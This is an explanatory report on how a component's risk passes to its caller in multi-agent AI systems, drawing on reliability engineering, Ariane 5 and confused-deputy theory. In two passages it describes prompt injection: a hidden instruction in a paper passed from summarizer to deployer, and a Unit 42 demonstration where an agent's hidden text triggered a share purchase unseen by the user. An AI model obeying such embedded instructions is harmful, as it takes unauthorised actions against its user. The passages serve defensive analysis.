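# Risk inheritance in decomposed AI systems: how a component's risk passes to the system that calls it

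## What it means for a caller to inherit risk

Risk inheritance is the process by which the risk of one part of a system becomes a risk for whoever uses that part. The phrase comes from Ozzie Gooen's documentation of late 2025 and belongs to the study of decomposed AI systems, in which several programs share work that a single model might otherwise do. One language model splits a request into smaller jobs, passes these to other models, a search tool or ordinary code, and combines the results. Developers have good reason to build this way because a narrow part is easier to test and restrict than a general model with access to everything. But a person who relies on the final answer also relies on every part that helped produce it, including parts they have never heard of. In the Delegation Risk Framework's *Introduction*, Gooen asks how much risk a user accepts when an AI assistant uses a plugin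 that calls another service that runs another model, and adds that most current systems have no principled answer.

### Components, callers and call graphs

A component is any part of a system that does a task when called. It can be a model, a tool, a piece of code, or an agent (a model that takes actions over several steps). A caller is the component or person that hands over the task and uses the result. Many components are also callers. A call graph is a diagram of which components call which, with an arrow for each call.

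Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, draw a graph of this kind for the AI agents of a financial institution. They place an arrow from agent X to agent Y whenever Y uses X's output or invokes X as a tool, so their arrows run from component to caller, the direction in which a fault spreads. Gooen's arrows carry the same information but follow the request, from caller to component. Narayanan and Nagaraj also forbid loops, because they settle each agent's status only after settling that of everything it depends on. When a real system contains a loop, such as an agent that keeps revising its own work, they draw a separate copy of the agent for each round, up to a fixed maximum.

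Narayanan and Nagaraj use the graph to separate an agent's own risk from the risk that reaches it through others. Each agent has a score for the harm it could do by itself. When an agent fails its tests, they add 15 points to the score of every agent that depends on it, directly or through other agents. In their simulation of 17 agents, the score of the agent that monitors trading limits rises from 20 to 35 when the trade-execution agent fails. They chose the 15 points as a setting, so a score of 35 ranks the monitor's risk but doesn't estimate a loss. *Before Agents Speak* (2026), which describes a method for predicting false statements in groups of agents, makes the same distinction, calling what an agent brings itself "intrinsic risk" and what passes between agents "propagation risk".

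### Risk as a list of harm modes

Estimating risk in money or lives requires more than a score. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) treats a risk analysis as the answer to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. It defines risk as the full list of things that can go wrong, each with its probability and damage.

In Gooen's vocabulary each line is a harm mode, one specific way in which a component can cause damage. Multiplying each probability by its damage and adding up the products gives the expected loss, which Gooen calls "delegation risk":

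expected loss = (p₁ × d₁) + (p₂ × d₂) + … + (pₙ × dₙ)

The simplest case, from the Delegation Risk Framework's *A Walk-Through*, involves no AI. Alice gives Bob $1,000 in cash to carry across town. She estimates a 2% chance that he loses it and a 1% chance that he steals it, which add $20 and $10 to her expected loss. A 5% chance of a delay that costs her $200 adds $10, and a 0.5% chance that $500 goes missing adds $2.50, for a total of $42.50. If her estimates are right, she would lose that much per trip on average over many trips.

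### Gooen's definition and the research assistant

Under Gooen's definition of risk inheritance, in the Delegation Risk Framework's *Glossary*, if A hands a task to B and B passes some of it on to C, C's harm modes become part of A's exposure. "Exposure" here means the list of possible harms, before anyone has put numbers on them. So A takes on C's harm modes whether or not A knows that C exists, and a further rule is needed to determine how much of C's risk A inherits.

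According to the Delegation Risk Framework's *About This Site*, Gooen wrote its roughly 100,000 words over a few days with substantial help from Claude, Anthropic's language model. The page describes the result as exploratory writing, with illustrative numbers, some details that may be false, and recommendations that nobody has validated in working systems. The framework's *Risk Inheritance Algorithms* gives "candidate" rules for combining trust scores along a chain, with an interpretation of each but no proofs. The framework is a proposal with useful vocabulary, and firmer results have to come from older fields.

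In the Delegation Risk Framework's main worked example, a human hands tasks to a Coordinator, which calls a Summarizer that reads papers and a Code Deployer that puts software into use. Each has two harm modes.

| Component | Harm mode | Probability | Damage | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarizer | Misrepresents a paper's findings | 0.02 | $5,000 (wrong research direction) | $100 |
| Summarizer | Leaks proprietary data | 0.001 | $50,000 (lost intellectual property) | $50 |
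| **Summarizer, total** | | | | **$150** |
| Code Deployer | Deploys buggy code | 0.05 | $20,000 (downtime) | $1,000 |
| Code Deployer | Deploys malicious code | 0.0001 | $1,000,000 (security breach) | $100 |
| **Code Deployer, total** | | | | **$1,100** |
| Coordinator | Misroutes a task | 0.01 | $2,000 (wasted effort) | $20 |
| Coordinator | Grants excessive permissions | 0.005 | $100,000 (misuse of the extra access) | $500 |
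| **Coordinator, total** | | | | **$520** |
| **Whole system** | | | | **$1,770** |

The human calls only the Coordinator but bears the risk from all six harm modes. The Coordinator itself accounts for $520 of that risk, and the two components it calls add $1,250. Inherited risk here means the part of a caller's risk that exists because it calls a given component. Removing the Code Deployer would lower the total by $1,100, and perhaps by more, since a Coordinator with fewer components to manage has fewer chances to grant one of them excessive permissions. A component's own risk and its inherited risk are therefore less separate than the table's subtotals suggest.

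The figures also need a period of time. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, part of an online engineering textbook, explains that the probability of an unwanted event usually means a probability per unit of time, so a risk in money comes out in euros per year. Gooen's table has no such unit, but the example compares the $1,770 with a budget of $2,000 a month, so the figures are probably monthly. If 0.05 were instead the chance of a bug in each deployment, and the Code Deployer ran 20 times a month, buggy code alone would cost $20,000 a month on average.

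Kaplan and Garrick would object to the last column. They call the formula "risk is probability times consequence" misleading because it equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance. In the table, a misread paper and a malicious deployment both come to $100, though the first wastes some research and the second costs a million dollars. Kaplan and Garrick hold that the risk is the full distribution of losses, of which the expected loss is only the mean. We still use expected loss here because it adds up easily across components, but two systems with the same total can have very different worst months.

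They also say that the scenarios must not overlap, or the same loss is counted twice. This could happen in Gooen's table. If the Coordinator grants the Code Deployer excessive permissions and malicious code then uses them, one breach could belong to two rows. They add that the list should include a line, with its own probability, for everything its compilers failed to think of. The research assistant's list has no such line, so $1,770 is the expected loss from six known harm modes.

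### Series and redundant arrangements

The risk a caller inherits from two components depends on how their failures combine. The simplest assumption is independence, which means that one component's failure doesn't change the probability that the other fails. The probability that both fail is then the product of their separate probabilities.

Two components are in series when the failure of either causes the harm. Suppose the human asks the assistant to summarize a new method and deploy code that implements it, and the job fails if the summary is false (probability 0.02) or the code is buggy (probability 0.05). If the two failures are independent, both steps succeed with probability 0.98 × 0.95 = 0.931, so the job fails with probability 0.069. Adding 0.02 and 0.05 gives 0.07, which is slightly too high because it double-counts the 0.001 probability that both steps fail. The expected losses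 in the table can be added exactly, whether or not the failures are independent, as long as the damages themselves add.

In a redundant arrangement, the harm occurs only if all the components fail. Gooen's example adds a verifier, a small program that checks each release and catches 99% of malicious ones. A breach now occurs only if the Code Deployer releases malicious code and the verifier misses it, which has a probability of 0.0001 × 0.01, or one in a million. The expected loss from malicious code drops from $100 to $1, and the system's total drops to $1,671. The documentation gives $671 because it mistakenly omits the $1,000 for ordinary bugs, which the verifier doesn't address. Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the two failures are independent, and a verifier that shares the Code Deployer's blind spots would catch much less.

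Safety engineers draw the same distinction in fault trees, which are diagrams that trace an accident back to its causes. An OR gate means any one failure is enough, and an AND gate means all must occur. Which gate applies depends on the harm as well as the wiring, so a component that lowers one inherited risk can raise another. For example, a breach requires both the Code Deployer and the verifier to fail, but a late release requires only one of them to fail, because a verifier that wrongly rejects good code delays the release as a broken deployer does.

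### Risk, authority and responsibility

Discussions of delegation often conflate risk, authority and responsibility. In a call graph, risk passes from component to caller, while authority passes from caller to component. Contracts and law determine who is responsible.

Authority is what a component is able and permitted to do. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report* describes delegated authority as originating elsewhere and staying within the conditions of the grant. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind proposal, recommends narrowing that authority at every step. An agent that passes on part of a task should pass on only the permissions that part needs, such as read-only access to one project folder. In the research assistant, the Summarizer needs to read papers and the Code Deployer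 needs to change live software. This difference largely explains why a compromised Code Deployer could do twenty times the damage of a leaking Summarizer.

Inherited risk can be confused with a risk budget, which is passed downwards. In the Delegation Risk Framework's *Exposure Cascade*, the board of an imaginary company accepts $5 million of expected harm, keeps $500,000 for its own decisions and hands the rest to the chief executive, and so on down to 200 employees with $3,000 each. These sums are limits set in advance. An employee with a $3,000 limit may bring $30,000 of expected loss, and the company inherits the full $30,000.

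Responsibility follows different rules. Tomašev and colleagues point out that if A hires B and B hires C, A has no contract with C. If C's work causes A a loss, A claims against B, and B must recover what it can from C. To keep blame from being spread too thinly in long chains, they suggest "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the human for fresh authority. A firebreak changes who pays for a failure, but it makes the failure less likely or less damaging only if it leads someone to choose or check components more carefully.

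The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, counts software as a product. If a manufacturer builds a defective component into its product, both the manufacturer and the component's maker are liable for the damage. An injured person can claim the whole sum from either, and whichever pays can pursue the other under national law. This liability matches risk inheritance only loosely. The directive compensates only natural persons, for injury, for damage to property that they do not use exclusively for work, and for loss of private data, so a company that loses $20,000 to an outage would have to seek compensation under its contracts. The directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, but a caller that uses a volunteer's library still inherits the library's faults.

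### Two halves of the question

When a component's risk passes to its caller, both the probability and the damage in each line of the research assistant's table can change. The Code Deployer ships buggy code with probability 0.05, but the human suffers only if nothing between the Code Deployer and the live system catches the bug. A malicious release costs $1,000,000, but only if the Code Deployer can reach systems worth that much. Of Gooen's remedies, a verifier lowers the probability but not the damage, while narrower permissions lower the damage even if the component fails as often as before. For any caller, we therefore need to work out how a component's chance of failing becomes the caller's chance of failing, and how a component's power to do damage becomes damage that the caller can cause or suffer.

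## How a component's failure becomes the caller's failure

A component can fail without harming its caller. The Code Deployer in Gooen's research assistant may have a bug that appears only on an old operating system the assistant never uses. It may release broken code that an automatic test rejects, or break a feature that nobody opens. The failure reaches the caller only if the caller calls the component, the component fails on the input it receives, the error gets past the caller's checks, and the caller's output or action depends on the wrong result.

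### Faults, errors and failures

In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues define a fault as the cause of an error, an error as the part of a system's state that may lead to a failure, and a failure as the event in which a system's service departs from correct service. A mistyped line of code, for example, is a fault. It has no effect until some input makes the program run that line and store, say, a wrong number. That number is an error, and if it reaches the output, the program has failed. For a caller that uses the output, this failure is an external fault, which can cause an error and then a failure in the caller.

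Avižienis and colleagues point out that many errors never reach the caller's output. Redundancy in the system, deliberate or accidental, may correct the error. The program may also overwrite the wrong value or never need it. In this report, masking covers any case in which an error is caught or has no effect before it reaches the caller's output, whereas Avižienis and colleagues reserve the word for systematic correction by design.

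They also treat dependence as a matter of degree. At one extreme, any failure of a component makes its caller fail, and at the other, the component cannot make its caller fail. Most callers are in between, and the probabilities of the four conditions above determine where.

### Four conditional probabilities

For one harm mode, the probability that the caller fails because of the component is a product:

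P(caller fails) = P(call) × P(failure | call) × P(escape | call, failure) × P(reliance | call, failure, escape)

The vertical bar means "given that". "Escape" means the error gets past the caller's checks, and "reliance" means the caller's output or action depends on the wrong result. Suppose 40% of requests need new code, the Code Deployer ships a bug in 5% of those, the tests miss 30% of its bugs, and half of the missed bugs affect something the user does. The caller then fails in this way on 0.4 × 0.05 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.003, or 0.3%, of requests, while the component fails on 5% of its calls.

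Multiplying the probabilities gives the right answer however strongly the steps influence one another, provided that each probability describes only the cases that got through the steps before it. The 30% must therefore be the share of the Code Deployer's own bugs that the tests miss. In practice, people measure the rates separately, on whatever test cases they have, and then multiply. This assumes that the steps are independent, and the result can be badly wrong.

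*A dynamic failure model for performing propagation and infection analysis* (Voas, 1990) describes the same structure inside a single program. A faulty line causes a failure if the program executes it, the line corrupts the program's data, and the corruption reaches the output. Voas called these steps execution, infection and propagation. If the program has only that one fault, its failure rate is the product of the rates of the three steps, each conditional on the one before. To estimate the infection rate, Voas's method replaces a line with a faulty variant, such as one that subtracts where it should add, and counts how often the data change. To estimate the propagation rate, it alters a stored value while the program runs and counts how often the output changes.

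The rate at which a fault corrupts data and the rate at which corrupted data reach the output come from separate experiments on different sets of errors. In one of Voas's examples, the fault corrupts the data on 50% of inputs, and corrupted data reach the output on 70%. If the two were independent, the failure rate would be 35%. But it could be as low as 20%, if the fault corrupts the data on all of the 30% of inputs where corrupted data would not reach the output, or as high as 50%, if it corrupts the data on none of them.

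Voas used the low end of such ranges to find places in a program where a fault could survive testing unnoticed. A caller who wants a safe estimate of inherited risk needs the high end, because the low end would be optimistic. Anyone who borrows propagation estimates from the testing literature should check which end of the range they came from.

*PIE* (Voas, 1992) presents the three estimates as a way to predict whether testing is likely to uncover a fault. The four-part product keeps that structure but splits propagation into escape and reliance, because the caller can change them separately. For example, the caller can add a test to lower the chance of escape, or lower reliance by having a human make the final decision with the component's answer as one of several inputs.

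### Why a component has no single failure rate

The caller can estimate the call probability from call logs or, for a monthly total, use the expected number of calls in a month instead. The probability of failure given a call is harder to estimate. Developers often publish an error rate for their component, but that rate applies to their own test inputs. The mix of inputs a component receives in use is called its operational profile, and it differs for every caller.

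Hamlet, Mason and Woit (2001) argue that a developer cannot certify a component for arbitrary use without knowing how buyers will use it, but that buying a component loses much of its appeal if every buyer must certify it again. *Theory of System Reliability Based on Components*, an earlier version of their theory, explains that a manufacturer can rate a mechanical part once, for any use within a stated tolerance, because the part's reliability depends on its physical environment, whereas the reliability of software depends on the inputs it receives.

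Their solution is a data sheet. The developer divides the possible inputs into classes and measures a failure rate f for each class. The buyer estimates the share h of its own calls that fall in each class and computes the component's reliability, meaning its probability of working correctly:

R = h₁(1 − f₁) + h₂(1 − f₂) + … + hₙ(1 − fₙ)

In their example, component B takes a whole number. It fails on 10% of numbers that are zero or negative, never fails between 1 and 100, and fails on 2% of numbers above 100. A caller that sends only negative numbers sees a failure rate of 10%, and a caller that sends only small positive ones sees none. The caller in the example, component A, takes the square root of a number's distance from 13, so it sends B practically nothing from the class where B does worst. About 76% of A's outputs exceed 100, which gives B a failure rate of 1.5%. With A's own failures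 included, the pair works 98.1% of the time. (The paper prints 88.3% because it enters A's failure rate on one class of inputs as 1 instead of 0.)

Even this calculation makes the doubtful assumption that B's 2% failure rate holds for A's outputs. B accepts numbers up to 65,535, and its developer measured the 2% by sampling evenly from everything above 100. A's outputs never exceed about 256, so all of its large outputs fall in less than 0.25% of that class, and B might fail on all of that range or none of it. Hamlet and colleagues assume an even spread of inputs within each class because users can rarely supply anything better. The data sheet is therefore useful only to the extent that the developer's classes match the inputs on which the component actually fails.

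They also warn that a caller can magnify a component's failures to any degree if the inputs it sends happen to concentrate where the component fails. They add that when a caller makes a mistake, it sends the component inputs that nobody planned for, which changes the component's failure rate.

Inputs are harder to divide into classes for a language model than for a function of one number. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) lists sensitivity to small changes in wording among the ways such models are unreliable. Two callers who want the same summary but phrase the request differently may therefore see different failure rates, and a Coordinator that writes the Summarizer's prompts partly determines the Summarizer's error rate. A caller that assigns tasks to components also changes the mix of tasks each one receives.

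To measure the failure probability, a caller needs a sample of its own inputs and a reliable way to judge the answers. If failures are rare, the sample must be very large. To show with 99% confidence that the Code Deployer releases malicious code no more than once in 10,000 deployments, the rate in Gooen's table, someone would have to examine about 46,000 deployments typical of this caller and find no malicious releases.

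### Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996 the European rocket Ariane 5 broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the loss to software reused from Ariane 4 in the inertial reference system, the unit that measures the rocket's attitude and movement. One routine converted a value related to horizontal velocity into a number format with an upper limit. Ariane 4's path kept the value safely below that limit for the first 40 seconds. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast, so the value exceeded the limit and the unit's computer shut itself down.

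The fault was already in the code on Ariane 4, where the chance that it would cause a failure in normal flight was close to zero. When investigators later ran the software with the Ariane 5 trajectory, it failed again in the same way. Ariane 4's successful flights were good evidence about the failure rate under that rocket's operational profile, but almost no evidence about the rate under Ariane 5's.

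All four conditions held that day, and a change to any one of them would probably have saved the rocket:

- **Call.** The routine aligned the unit before launch and had no purpose on Ariane 5 after lift-off. Engineers left it running to keep the software the same as on Ariane 4.
- **Failure.** The new trajectory produced a value that the old one could not reach.
- **Escape.** Engineers had identified seven variables that could cause this kind of crash and protected four of them, since they wanted to keep the computer's workload under 80%. They left this one unprotected because they wrongly believed it had a large margin of safety. The backup unit ran identical software and had failed a fraction of a second earlier. The active unit then sent diagnostic data to the main computer, which processed them as flight data.
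- **Reliance.** The main computer steered by those numbers. It swung the nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred, and the air forces on the turning rocket tore it apart.

The Board found that no test of the unit had used Ariane 5 trajectory data, and that the full flight simulations had used a software stand-in for it. It concluded that a test with realistic flight signals would have exposed the problem. It recommended switching off the alignment routine after lift-off, which sets the call probability to zero. It also recommended including trajectory data in specifications and tests, so that the failure probability is measured under Ariane 5's flight profile. ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996) committed the programme to both.

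### Checks, masking and the verifier

The escape probability is the share of a component's errors that the caller's checks miss. One way to measure it is to run the checks on outputs known to be wrong and count how many pass. These test errors need to resemble the component's real ones, because a check that catches every obvious mistake may miss subtle ones.

Callers can catch a component's errors much more easily in some kinds of work than in others. Reid and colleagues write that AI agents do best in software engineering, where a program can verify the output and errors surface quickly, and that they struggle in fields such as law, where a qualified practitioner has to judge the result. Someone who delegates legal research can lower the escape probability only by paying an expert to check the work, and needs a second expert to find out how much the first one misses.

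The Delegation Risk Framework includes a verifier, a formally verified program that catches 99% of malicious releases. The table below shows how this check changes the figures, with the call and reliance probabilities both set to 1, as Gooen's figures imply.

| Code Deployer harm mode | Failure | Escape | Damage | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious code, no verifier | 0.0001 | 1 | $1,000,000 | $100 |
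| Malicious code, with verifier | 0.0001 | 0.01 | $1,000,000 | $1 |
| Buggy code, no verifier | 0.05 | 1 | $20,000 | $1,000 |
| Buggy code, with verifier | 0.05 | 1 | $20,000 | $1,000 |

These rows give the corrected system total of $1,671. Gooen's revised table lists only malicious code, at $1, and the page's total of $671 replaces the Code Deployer's whole $1,100 with that $1.

This slip changes whether the verifier is worth running. At the mistaken figure of $671, the verifier seems to remove 62% of the system's risk and leave two thirds of the $2,000 monthly budget free. At the correct figure of $1,671, it removes less than 6% of the risk, and the system uses 84% of its budget. If the verifier cost $500 a month to run, it would look worthwhile at the mistaken figure but would actually lose about $400 a month. An ordinary test suite that caught half of the bugs would save $500, five times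 as much as the verifier.

A check therefore needs a separate escape probability for each harm mode, and a 99% catch rate means little unless the harm mode is specified. The 99% also applies to a particular operational profile, meaning some collection of malicious releases, and an attacker who can study the verifier will send the kind that passes. A formal proof doesn't solve this problem, because it shows only that the program follows its specification, not that the specification covers every malicious release.

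Reliance is harder to observe than escape, because when a caller ignores a wrong answer, its output doesn't show that there was an error. Voas's propagation experiment can measure reliance when applied one level up, to the caller. The tester replaces a component's correct output with a plausible wrong one, runs the caller to the end, and records whether its final output or action changes. If the Coordinator gives the same recommendation whether or not the Summarizer misreports a paper's sample size, that error has a low reliance probability for now. That probability can rise without any change to the Summarizer, for example if someone edits the Coordinator's instructions to weigh studies by size.

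Avižienis and colleagues warn that masking can also conceal a gradual loss of the redundancy it depends on. If one of two backup checks stops working and the other still catches everything, the caller's output stays correct and nobody learns that errors will get through if that one fails too. For this reason, they note, practical designs usually detect and report the errors they mask.

### From one call to a whole system

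Cheung (1980), in *A User-Oriented Software Reliability Model*, observed that people can get reliable service from software with known errors as long as their requests don't use the defective parts. The reliability of the service then depends on how reliable each component is and how often users' requests reach it.

Cheung's model treats one run of a program as a walk from component to component. Component i works correctly with probability Rᵢ and then passes control to component j with probability Pᵢⱼ. In the statement by Wang, Pan and Chen, in *Architecture-Based Software Reliability Modeling*, these form a matrix M with entries M(i, j) = Rᵢ × Pᵢⱼ, each of which is the probability that i works and hands over to j. If every run starts at component 1 and ends at component k, the reliability of the system is

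R = Rₖ × [(I − M)⁻¹]₁ₖ

where I is the identity matrix and the subscript picks out row 1, column k. (Wang and colleagues write the same quantity with determinants.) The inverse equals the infinite sum I + M + M² + M³ + …, and the entry of Mⁿ in row 1, column k is the probability of arriving at the last component after exactly n handovers with no failure on the way. The sum covers every possible route, including routes that loop back. The factor Rₖ is there because the last component must work too.

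Suppose every request to the research assistant starts with the Coordinator, which routes it correctly with probability 0.99, and ends with the Summarizer, which reports correctly with probability 0.98. In between, 40% of requests pass through the Code Deployer, which ships working code with probability 0.95. The formula gives a reliability of 0.99 × (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.95) × 0.98 = 0.951. If every request needed code, the reliability would be 0.922, even though no component had become less reliable.

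Wang and colleagues estimate the handover probabilities from use, dividing the number of times control passes from component i to component j by the total number of handovers out of i. They extended Cheung's model to cover backup components and components that run at the same time. When they applied it to an industrial financial system, the estimated reliability was close to the observed one. This is encouraging, but it is only one system.

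Cheung's model includes the call and failure probabilities but sets escape and reliance to 1, so that any failure of any component the system uses counts as a failure of the system. Cortellessa and Grassi (2007), in *A Modeling Approach to Analyze the Impact of Error Propagation on Reliability*, write that, as far as they know, every earlier analytic model made this assumption. They give each component a further number, the probability e that it passes on an error it receives. For a component with failure probability f and a single source of input,

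P(wrong output) = f + (1 − f) × e × P(wrong input)

The full version adds up the wrong inputs from every component that might have handed over control, weighting each by the probability of that handover. Setting e = 1 for every component amounts to assuming, as the earlier models do, that no component ever masks an error.

In a model of a cash machine, the designer must choose between two versions of the account manager, with failure probabilities of 0.004 and 0.008. If neither version masks any errors, the system's reliability is 0.4745 with the first and 0.4594 with the second, so the designer picks the first. But if the second version masks 10% of the errors that reach it, the system's reliability with that version rises to 0.7094, which makes it the better choice even though it fails twice as often.

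Masking matters far more in some components than in others. In the same model, the system's reliability is over 200 times more sensitive to the account manager's propagation probability than to the user interface's. A designer who can add only one check could use this calculation to decide where to put it. But the result depends on knowing e, and Cortellessa and Grassi list estimating their parameters as an open issue. They also say that their model lets errors travel only between explicitly connected components. Two AI agents that write to the same folder can spoil each other's work without either calling the other, and a calculation based only on the call graph would miss this.

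*Before Agents Speak* applies a version of the same formula to language-model agents. It combines each agent's own chance of making a false statement with the chance that a false statement from another agent infects it. For an agent that listens to one other, the formula is identical to the equation above. For an agent that listens to several, it multiplies the chances of escaping infection from each, which assumes that the infections are independent. The method estimates all the probabilities from the agents' role descriptions, the question and the pattern of connections, before any agent has run.

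In tests on general-knowledge, mathematics and medical questions, the method's average AUROC was 84.6%. AUROC is the probability that the method assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen agent that fails than to one that doesn't. The score is useful for deciding which agent to inspect first. But it depends only on the order of the estimates, so doubling every probability would leave it unchanged. A caller therefore cannot yet multiply the estimates by a damage in dollars and trust the result.

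## How a component's power to do damage passes to its caller

Once a component's failure reaches its caller, the size of the loss depends largely on what the component was able to do. The Delegation Risk Framework's *Core Concepts* gives the example of an employee who can sign company checks. A clerical error (probability 0.01) would cost $1,000, an unauthorized payment (0.001) $50,000 and fraud (0.0001) $500,000, for an expected loss of $110. Even if the employee normally pays only for stationery, a fraudulent check can be for any amount the bank will honor. If the bank refused checks above $10,000, and each harm involved a single check, the expected loss would fall to $21, with the probabilities unchanged.

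For this reason, a caller cannot judge a component's risk by the importance of its task. *Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro, 2003) illustrates this with Solitaire, which needs only to draw in its window, receive mouse clicks and perhaps save one file. On ordinary operating systems it runs with all the user's authority, so it could search the user's email and sell what it finds without breaking any system rule.

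A component's authority limits only the harm it can do by acting. In the Delegation Risk Framework's example of a $1,000 delivery, Bob cannot lose or steal more than the $1,000 he carries. But if he arrives late, Alice misses a deal, which costs her $200. If the deal were worth $50,000, a late delivery would cost her $50,000, even though Bob would still be carrying only $1,000. This kind of damage depends on the task, and narrower permissions do not reduce it. Alice can reduce it only by leaving more time or having another way to pay.

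### What a component can lead its caller to do

A component can also cause damage that it has no permission to cause, by leading another component to do it. Miller and Shapiro distinguish a program's permissions, which cover what it can do directly, from its authority, which also includes the effects it can cause through other programs. In their example, Alice has permission to read a password file and Bob does not. If Alice sends Bob copies of the text, Bob has authority to read the file, though he still lacks permission. So far, "authority" has meant what they call "permission". "Indirect authority" will mean what a component can cause through others.

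*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code, in the same directory as its billing file. The compiler recorded statistics in that directory, so staff gave it permission to write to any file there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user entered the name of the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

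Hardy argues that the code for debugging output was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong when staff gave the compiler its extra permission. The compiler then had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and its own permission, and no way to specify which one to use. A list of forbidden file names would not have solved the problem, because staff would have had to update it for every new sensitive file. Tymshare added a command for choosing between the two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two.

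Hardy's solution is the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and grants access to it. The compiler would hold one capability for the statistics file, and the user would give the compiler another for the debugging output. A user who can't access the billing file has no capability for that file to give the compiler, so the trick fails even if nothing checks file names.

In Gooen's research assistant, the Coordinator is in the compiler's position. The Summarizer cannot deploy code, but the Coordinator relies on its summaries and can order a deployment. Suppose a paper contains a hidden instruction to install a malicious software package, the Summarizer reports it as a step in the method, and the Coordinator passes it to the Code Deployer. The damage is then the $1,000,000 listed for the Code Deployer. If the Summarizer passed on such an instruction with probability 0.001 a month,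 and the Coordinator acted on it 5% of the time, this route would add 0.001 × 0.05 × $1,000,000 = $50 a month to the Summarizer's $150, unless Gooen's figure for malicious code already includes it.

The Decentralized Identity Foundation's draft report instead assigns authority to whatever carries out the action, so systems that only give advice influence decisions but do not exercise authority. That rule is sensible for deciding who needed approval, but it would be a misleading guide to damage because it would put the Summarizer's authority at zero.

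Miller and Shapiro describe two ways to set an upper limit on indirect authority. The cautious way considers only which programs can reach which others, and assumes that every program is hostile. In the research assistant, it puts the damage the Summarizer could do at $1,000,000 or more, because a path leads from the Summarizer through the Coordinator to the Code Deployer. The other way also considers how the programs in between behave, and can give a much lower limit. If the Coordinator were a short piece of ordinary code that never sent summary text to the Code Deployer, an engineer could read the code and rule out the path. Nobody can yet do this for a language model, so the cautious limit is safer for a Coordinator built on one.

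*Control the Chain, Secure the System* (Kolhe, 2026) recounts a demonstration by the security research team Unit 42. A financial assistant asked a malicious research agent for market news. The agent returned a summary with hidden instructions, and the assistant bought ten shares while the user saw only the news. Elsewhere Kolhe writes that the research agent had inherited access to the buying tool, which would make this a case of excessive permissions rather than a confused deputy. Kolhe also works for Okta, which sells identity software for AI agents. Even so, the demonstration shows that an agent can turn another agent's text into a purchase.

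### Narrowing permissions at each hand-off

The usual remedy is the step-by-step narrowing of permissions that Tomašev and colleagues recommend, which the Decentralized Identity Foundation calls attenuation. Suppose the Code Deployer can change only one internal project, where an outage would cost $2,000 and a breach $50,000. (These two figures are invented; the others are Gooen's.)

| Code Deployer harm mode | Probability | Damage, all systems | Expected loss | Damage, one project | Expected loss |
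|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buggy code | 0.05 | $20,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 | $100 |
| Malicious code | 0.0001 | $1,000,000 | $100 | $50,000 | $5 |
| **Total** | | | **$1,100** | | **$105** |

One deployment in 20 still has a bug, but the whole system's expected loss falls from $1,770 to $775. Gooen's verifier lowered it only to $1,671. The narrower permission reduces the damage from every harm mode that works through the Code Deployer, including unlisted ones.

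How a caller narrows a permission depends on how it grants access. Miller and Shapiro compare two Unix commands that copy a file. The command "cp" receives the names of two files and has to open them itself, so it needs access to every file the user might name. The command "cat", when the user redirects its input and output, receives two files that are already open, and that is all the access it needs. (On a standard system, it runs with the user's full authority anyway.)

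Online services mostly use OAuth tokens, credentials that let one service act in another on a customer's behalf. According to Kolhe, a holder cannot restrict such a token without going back to the server that issued it, so an agent that delegates a task tends to pass on the token with all its permissions. Newer formats such as Macaroons and Biscuits let any holder add a signed restriction that later holders cannot remove. The Coordinator could add "read only" and "this folder only" before handing a token to the Summarizer. Kolhe notes that no major identity provider supports these formats natively.

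An O'Reilly article, whose author is developing a rival format, recommends that an agent always receive strictly fewer permissions than the agent that calls it. In its example, a payer asks a bookkeeping agent to make a payment, and the bookkeeping agent passes the request to a banking agent. Only the banking agent needs permission to move money, which breaks the article's own rule because the banking agent can do something its caller cannot. This arrangement also recreates Tymshare's problem. A compromised bookkeeping agent could not move money itself, but it could ask the banking agent to, and the banking agent would see a request from an authorized bookkeeper. Under Hardy's solution, the payer would issue a permission for one payment, of one amount, to one recipient, and the banking agent would need to see it before paying.

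The research assistant could work the same way. The human would attach to each request a permission to change one named project, and the Coordinator would have no standing right to deploy anything. A planted instruction to change a different project would fail. An instruction that corrupts the code for the permitted project would still succeed, since the human authorized a deployment there, but the damage would be limited to what can be done through that project.

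Narrowing an agent's permissions also has drawbacks. The Decentralized Identity Foundation points out that agents based on language models work out their approach as they go, so nobody can fully predict which permissions a task will need. An agent with too few will stop or keep asking for more. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Chari and colleagues, 2026) treats an agent's "reach", the set of acts available to it, as separate from its accuracy and its values. In its model, greater reach can give an agent better opportunities as well as more dangerous ones, and can make it worthwhile to delegate even to an agent whose values differ somewhat from the user's. An expected-loss table leaves out the useful work lost when a caller cuts the Code Deployer's access, so the caller needs to count that work separately.

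### The Salesloft Drift thefts of August 2025

Drift is a sales chatbot from Salesloft. Customers gave it OAuth tokens to connect it to other services, most often Salesforce, where many companies keep their customer records. In this report's terms, each customer was a caller and Drift was a component with some of the customer's authority.

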